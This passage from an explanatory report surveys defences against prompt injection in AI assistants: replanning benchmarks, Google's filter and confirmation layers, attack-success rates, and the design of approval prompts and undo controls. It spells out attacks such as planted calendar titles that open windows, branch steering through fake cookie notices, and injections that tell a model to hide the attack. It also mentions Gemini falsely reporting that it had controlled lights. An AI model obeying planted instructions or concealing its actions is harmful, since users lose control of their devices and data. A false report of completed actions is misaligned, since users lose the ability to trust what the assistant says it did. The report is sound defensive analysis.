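Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo hides this problem because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. (Costa and colleagues classify about 20 as dependent on data, but they include tasks where the data affects only the answer.) *AgentDyn* has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require replanning. They take about seven steps on average and involve three apps, compared with three or four steps and usually one app in AgentDojo.

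CaMeL and other designs that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer tasks on this test. Progent, which writes a set of permissions for each request, also completed far fewer, because it had trouble choosing the right permissions when there were more tools. Li and colleagues conclude that nearly all existing defences are still far from ready for real use.

Their tasks also include outside instructions that the agent should follow, such as a notice on a checkout page telling customers to log in. In a home, a boiler engineer's invitation might ask for the heating to stay off until the repair is finished, and a sensible assistant would then not warm the house at 17:45. An assistant designed to ignore every instruction in outside content would turn the heating on anyway, while one that obeyed them all would be open to attack.

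*AgentDyn* and AgentDojo are tests at opposite extremes. Every task in *AgentDyn* requires replanning. People's actual requests presumably fall between the two, and warming the house by a certain time is close to the easy end.

One response is to plan for more situations in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. The planning model never receives the screen's contents, so it writes a plan with a branch for each situation it can predict, such as a cookie notice blocking the page. These plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

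They also remained open to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The model that reads the screen then sends the agent down the "close the cookie notice" branch of its plan, and the agent clicks on the attacker's link while following that plan exactly. A policy on tool calls is little help because clicks are hard to check. Taps in screen automation on phones are just as hard to check, so that automation would presumably have the same weakness.

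Kolluri and colleagues, who include some of FIDES's designers, built Prudentia, an agent that has access to the labels and rules and can plan to avoid breaking them. When it needs to read untrusted text before acting, it can ask the user to vouch for the text. If a friend emails a to-do list with ten items, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. With the model o4-mini, this cut the number of approvals needed for AgentDojo's tasks from about 37 under FIDES to 19, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 75.7% to 73.2%. The risk is that if the friend's email contains a planted instruction, the user vouches for that too.

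Kolluri and colleagues also argue convincingly that earlier comparisons overstated how much these designs limit an agent. Those studies compared a protected agent that could never ask for help with an unprotected one that could do anything without asking. If both must get approval for risky actions, the protected agent needs it less often, because the code can show that many of those actions are safe. When no approvals were available, an ordinary agent using o3-mini completed 24% of the tasks, FIDES 50% and Prudentia 59%.

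### From prototypes to products

These results come from research prototypes. Kolluri and colleagues write that commercial agents, including GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, instead ask people to confirm consequential actions. OpenClaw and the similar agents that Pirch and colleagues examined don't deliberately isolate their tools from one another. Pirch and colleagues think isolation is feasible, for example by giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs. Gemini's private agent contexts in early 2025 were a partial version of this in a product with many users.

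Recurring jobs look like the easiest place to start. The Monday job that summarizes email and blocks out time in the calendar takes the same steps each week, so the assistant could lock in those steps when the user sets up the job. This would keep a planted email from adding a step that opens a window in the house, though the email could still put a false appointment in the calendar.

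## How much do filters, confirmations and undo controls stop?

The assistants most people use today rely on simpler defences than these prototypes. Companies train the model to resist planted instructions, put filters around it, and have it ask the user before doing something risky. How well this works depends on how often each defence fails and how easily an attacker can try again.

### Google's five layers

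In its June 2025 post, Google describes five defences that work alongside Gemini's training. They act at different points, so several would apply in turn to a calendar title planted to make Gemini open a window.

*Content classifiers* are separate models that look for malicious instructions in emails, files and other material before Gemini uses it. Gemini leaves out any fetched item that contains such instructions and answers from the rest, or gives no answer if every item contains them. No other layer can keep the planted title out of the context, so a correct detection protects every connected app, including in later turns.

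Classifiers have trouble detecting injections that look harmless. Many genuine emails contain instructions, such as a request to send a report by Friday, and a filter that removed them all would make the assistant useless for email. EchoLeak's email and Miggo's invitation both contained instructions that looked this ordinary.

Google also surrounds outside content with reminders to do the user's task and ignore instructions in the content. These reminders apply whichever app the attack targets, but they only make the model less likely to follow instructions in the title.

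Link and formatting checks act on Gemini's answers. Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses, which blocks the method EchoLeak used to send data out. It also removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service considers dangerous. The image rule is stronger because it covers every outside address, whereas Safe Browsing may not yet have flagged an attacker's new site. Either check can stop a planted title from leaking an email through a web address, but they don't stop it from opening the window, because that command goes to the smart-home service and involves no link.

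*Confirmation* means the assistant asks for the user's approval before it acts. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three it found and waits for approval. This layer can stop an attack that has got past all the others, but only if Google requires approval for that action and the user says no.

The last layer is a notice that tells the user Gemini has blocked something suspicious and links to a help page. It might make the user warier of the sender, but it appears only after another defence has worked.

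The post gives no success rate for any of the five. It does cite Gmail's rate of blocking more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that is weak evidence of how well the five stop instructions aimed at an assistant.

By April 2026, Google had put its rules on confirmations, web addresses and *tool chaining* (which tools may run after which others) into one central policy engine. Gavish says staff can change these rules quickly, for instance to block text that matches a known pattern, without retraining a model. Tool-chaining rules could be the most effective at stopping attacks from spreading between apps, because a rule against controlling smart-home devices after reading the calendar would work however an attacker worded the event title. Gavish doesn't say which combinations Google forbids. Google tests each improvement by running simulated attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs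 with the defence on and then off.

### What Google added on Android in 2026

Google's 2026 safeguards for phones cover tasks in which Gemini operates other apps. In its post on Android, Google says that Gemini starts such a task only when the user tells it to and is designed to ask before buying anything. Google also planned a switch for each app and new protection against prompt injection within Android, describing the protection only as similar to Chrome's existing protection.

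Restricting Gemini to apps the user has allowed is more useful against attacks that cross apps than filters, confirmations or undo controls. Text planted in a food app can't make Gemini open a messaging app the user hasn't allowed, though it can still make Gemini misuse the food app.

According to Google's help page on screen automation, Gemini hands some steps, such as completing a transaction, back to the user. This is probably safer than asking the user a yes-or-no question, because the user has to look at the app's own screen, which shows the real price and address.

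According to the same page, these safeguards don't guarantee protection, and monitoring is "the most important way to protect against risk". But most people give an assistant a task because they don't want to watch over it, so this defence will often be missing.

### How often current models give in

Model training has produced the largest measured improvement. Much of the evidence comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. It ran a public contest with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in Britain and the United States, in which competitors tried to hijack agents through outside content without the user noticing (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In the contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model was vulnerable to some of them (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

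Gray Swan later selected 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests as a fixed test. The attacks cover coding, tool use and operating a computer, and are meant to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money. The score is the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds within a set number of attempts, averaged over the harmful actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a score of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

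Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better still in July figures quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company.

| Model | Attempts allowed | At least one success | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier |
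| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 | 2.6% | Schneier |
| Muse Spark | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice in the table with different scores, so the two companies must have used different attacks or settings. The scores therefore don't establish that Opus 5 is about four times as resistant as Astra. Comparisons within one company's figures are safer.

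OpenAI's internal tests give much lower rates. They use GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI says GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again with a better one. Its indirect attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, down from 3.77% against Sol. However, OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so the test partly measures how well Astra learned to resist this particular attacker.

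The choice of test can even reverse a ranking. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives internal failure rates for three versions of GPT-5.6: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna the safest. In the figures that Schneier quotes, Sol is the safest and Luna the least safe, with a failure rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts. Someone who relies on one table could choose the wrong model for an assistant.

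The setting also makes a large difference. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. This is rare public evidence of how much safeguards around a model add, and it suggests a real but limited benefit against a persistent attacker. The benefit may be smaller for newer models if they block more attacks themselves.

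Google's posts give no comparable rates for Gemini, so outsiders can't compare it directly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* mentions rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but those models date from late 2025 and have since been superseded.

These figures don't give the chance that a particular household will suffer an attack, which also depends on how many attackers try and what the assistant can reach. OpenAI's description of the Gray Swan test doesn't mention heaters or windows, and a model that has learned to resist instructions to pay strangers may be less likely to resist an instruction to open a window.

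### Why one per cent can be a lot

Suppose that a planted instruction succeeds 1% of the time and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that all of n attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each invitation independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). At 0.21%, Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's internal test, that chance falls to about 19%. Better training helps, but to keep the overall risk from rising, it has to lower the success rate per attempt as fast as attackers increase the number of attempts.

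Real attempts are not fully independent, so the formula tends to overestimate what plain repetition achieves against a mixed set of targets. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder gives a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The likely reason for the gap is that 4.7% is an average over easy and hard cases. Attacks on the easy cases succeed early, and repeating an attack achieves little in the hard cases, where it almost never works.

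An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one who just repeats the same attack. They can also practise on their own account with the same assistant, then send the victim only the version that worked. The victim would see one odd invitation instead of a hundred. However, the company may notice repeated attacks from one account and retrain its filters before the attacker is ready.

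Several layers together can lower the rate further. In an invented example, a classifier misses 10% of planted titles, the model follows 5% of those it receives, and the user approves half of the resulting requests. If these failures were independent, 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25% of attempts would succeed, and a hundred attempts would have about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once.

The layers may also fail on the same attack. An injection worded like an ordinary request is harder for a classifier to spot, harder for the model to reject and easier for a user to approve. Multiplying the three failure rates would then make the assistant look safer than it is.

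### What a request for approval has to show

A user can judge a confirmation request only if they know what the assistant is about to do, what it will act on, and why. A message that just reads "Continue?" includes none of this. A more useful message would be "Open the bedroom window at the flat? This conversation includes an invitation from someone outside your contacts", which gives the action, the target and where the instruction may have come from.

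A confirmation prompt has to identify the target specifically. For an email, it should show the full address, because anyone can choose a familiar display name. For a payment, it should show the account and the amount. Even then, the user may not recognize the details. In Ji and colleagues' test, the homeowner wanted to let their daughter in but probably didn't know her ID by heart, so a prompt showing the attacker's ID would have looked fine. A warning that the ID came from a message someone else could edit would have helped more.

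Showing the source of an action is harder than showing the action itself, because an ordinary assistant can't trace a tool call back to a line in its context. If the model explains its reasons, that explanation may come from an injection. The product can at least list the outside content in the conversation, as in the window example, but in a long conversation the list may be too long to be useful.

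Conventional software should write the confirmation message from the actual tool call. If the model writes it, planted text that has influenced the model's output can also influence what the user reads.

How well confirmations work also depends on what triggers them. OpenAI gives Astra a written policy on when it must pause for confirmation, for example before certain messages and purchases. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and harmful outcomes overall from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's overall rate was already lower and fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, while its data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

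These results show that asking the user to confirm can prevent many mistakes, especially mistaken purchases. They are weaker evidence about injections, because OpenAI designed the tests around confusing situations, and the model itself has to notice that the confirmation policy applies. An injection that takes over the model's next decision could also make it skip the question, unless a conventional program holds the tool call until the user answers. Google's policy engine appears to hold calls this way, since Gavish lists user confirmation among the defences that don't depend on a model's judgement.

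### When to ask, and how often

Google mostly decides when to ask for confirmation based on the type of action, such as deleting events or buying something. Nassi and colleagues propose asking based on whether outside data is involved.

A confirmation rule based on the type of action requires approval even when the user has just typed the exact command, and it misses actions that seem minor, such as turning on a smart plug that powers a heater. A rule based on whether the assistant has read outside data would cover the smart plug, but an assistant that has read the calendar has nearly always taken in something a stranger could have written. The assistant might then ask before every action for the rest of the conversation.

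Combining the two would reduce the number of prompts. The assistant could ask for confirmation only when an action has serious effects and its context contains outside content, including content from earlier turns. It wouldn't need to ask before turning on the bedroom lamp in a fresh conversation. It would ask before opening a window if it had already read the week's calendar events, even if the user's latest message was only a thank-you. Someone would still have to decide which devices can have serious effects, which depends on the household.

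Limiting the number of approval prompts matters because people stop reading them when they see too many. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 20 times a week and an attacker triggers one of those requests in a year. The user would see roughly a thousand harmless requests for each harmful one, and approving them all unread would be right 99.9% of the time. A prompt for a rare, dangerous action should therefore look different from the usual ones, so that the user doesn't approve it out of habit.

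### Approval by voice

Spoken approval is harder to design well than approval on a screen. A screen can show an email address, an amount and a sender together, and the user can reread them. A speaker has to read them out one at a time, and few people will listen to a full account number while cooking. If the designer shortens the question, it may leave out the details that would have revealed the attack.

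A spoken "yes" also doesn't name an action, so the software has to work out which question it answers. On a shared speaker, it may come from a guest. According to The Hacker News, researchers reported in June 2026 that message notifications could defeat Gemini's check on spoken approval, a flaw that Google had fixed by November 2025.

For serious actions, an assistant could ask for confirmation on the user's phone and wait for an answer. Or it could require the user to name the action and the device, which is harder to do by accident than saying yes. Both make the assistant slower, and a driver shouldn't read a phone. In a car, it may be better to postpone the action until the drive is over, unless the driver asked for it directly.

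### Running the request twice

Nassi and colleagues also propose that the assistant compare what it would do with and without outside content, and ask the user whenever the two differ. This would have worked well against the window attack. When the user sends a polite reply, an assistant that has seen the planted title tries to open a window, while one that has never seen it has no reason to do anything. The comparison has to remove the title from earlier turns too, or both versions of the conversation will contain it.

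Comparing a run that includes outside content with one that omits it works much less well when the user wants the assistant to act on what it reads. An assistant can't know when to warm the house without the calendar, so the two runs will differ on every genuine request of that kind. The user then gets the same confirmation prompt whether the finishing time is true or comes from an event planted by an attacker. Answers also differ whenever the user asks for a summary of emails, because the run without them has nothing to summarize. A designer would therefore do better to compare tool calls than wording.

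The method also takes more time and computing, since the assistant has to do much of its work twice. Language models can produce different results on two identical runs, which would cause some false alarms. Nassi and colleagues did not build or test the method, so their study doesn't show how many alarms it would raise in a normal week. It seems best suited to requests where the user expects no action, such as asking about today's schedule.

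### Countdowns and notices

A countdown shows the user what is about to happen, with a button to cancel it. Some email programs hold a message this way for a few seconds after the user presses "send". Nassi and colleagues recommend countdowns as a last resort and leave them out of their risk estimates, because they make the user responsible for stopping the attack.

With a countdown, the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it, whereas with a confirmation nothing happens until the user answers. Countdowns are less annoying, but they fail when nobody is looking at the screen. A job scheduled for nine on Monday could count down on a phone in a coat pocket and then open the window. Countdowns suit actions that are easy to reverse and that the user has just requested, but they are a poor choice for scheduled jobs.

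Notices sent after an attack can be useful even when prevention has failed. Nassi and colleagues want assistants to report every operation they carry out. The notices described in Google's 2025 post cover only attacks that Google has blocked, so users hear nothing about the attacks that get past the filters, which are the ones they most need to know about. The planned Android history of which apps an assistant has used is closer to what Nassi and colleagues want.

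The software that runs the tools should send the notice, rather than the assistant in its normal answer, because an injection can tell the model to hide the attack, as in EchoLeak. Concealment was also one of the competitors' aims in the Gray Swan contest. A good notice would also name any outside content in the conversation, so that someone who finds a window open could delete the invitation that carried the injection before it causes anything else.

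### What an undo button can undo

Nassi and colleagues propose pairing each notice with a way to reverse the action, such as a button that closes the window again. This only partly undoes some effects. Ending the Zoom call, for example, doesn't erase what the attacker has already seen or recorded.

| Effect | What the user can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Light turned on | Turn it off | Usually nothing, unless it set off another device |
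| Calendar event deleted | Restore or recreate it | A missed meeting |
| False fact saved in memory | Delete it | Answers and decisions that relied on it |
| Window opened | Close it | The effects of anyone or any rain getting in |
| Heater turned on | Turn it off | Damage or injury |
| Email sent | Send a correction | The recipient's copy |
| Video streamed | End the call | Whatever the attacker saw or recorded |
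| Private data sent to a website | Change any exposed passwords | The attacker's copy |

A fast response matters for most physical effects. Someone who sees a notice within seconds may be able to turn off a heater before it does any damage, but by that evening it may be too late. Speed makes little difference once an email has been sent or data has leaked, so those actions need a check beforehand. So does opening a window in an empty home, because nobody is there to close it and the assistant may not be able to tell whether a burglar is watching.

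The undo button should send its command directly to the device rather than through the assistant, because the injected text may still be in the conversation and could also affect the next request. The button should then show the device's actual state, since Gemini on smartwatches had reported controlling lights when nothing had happened.
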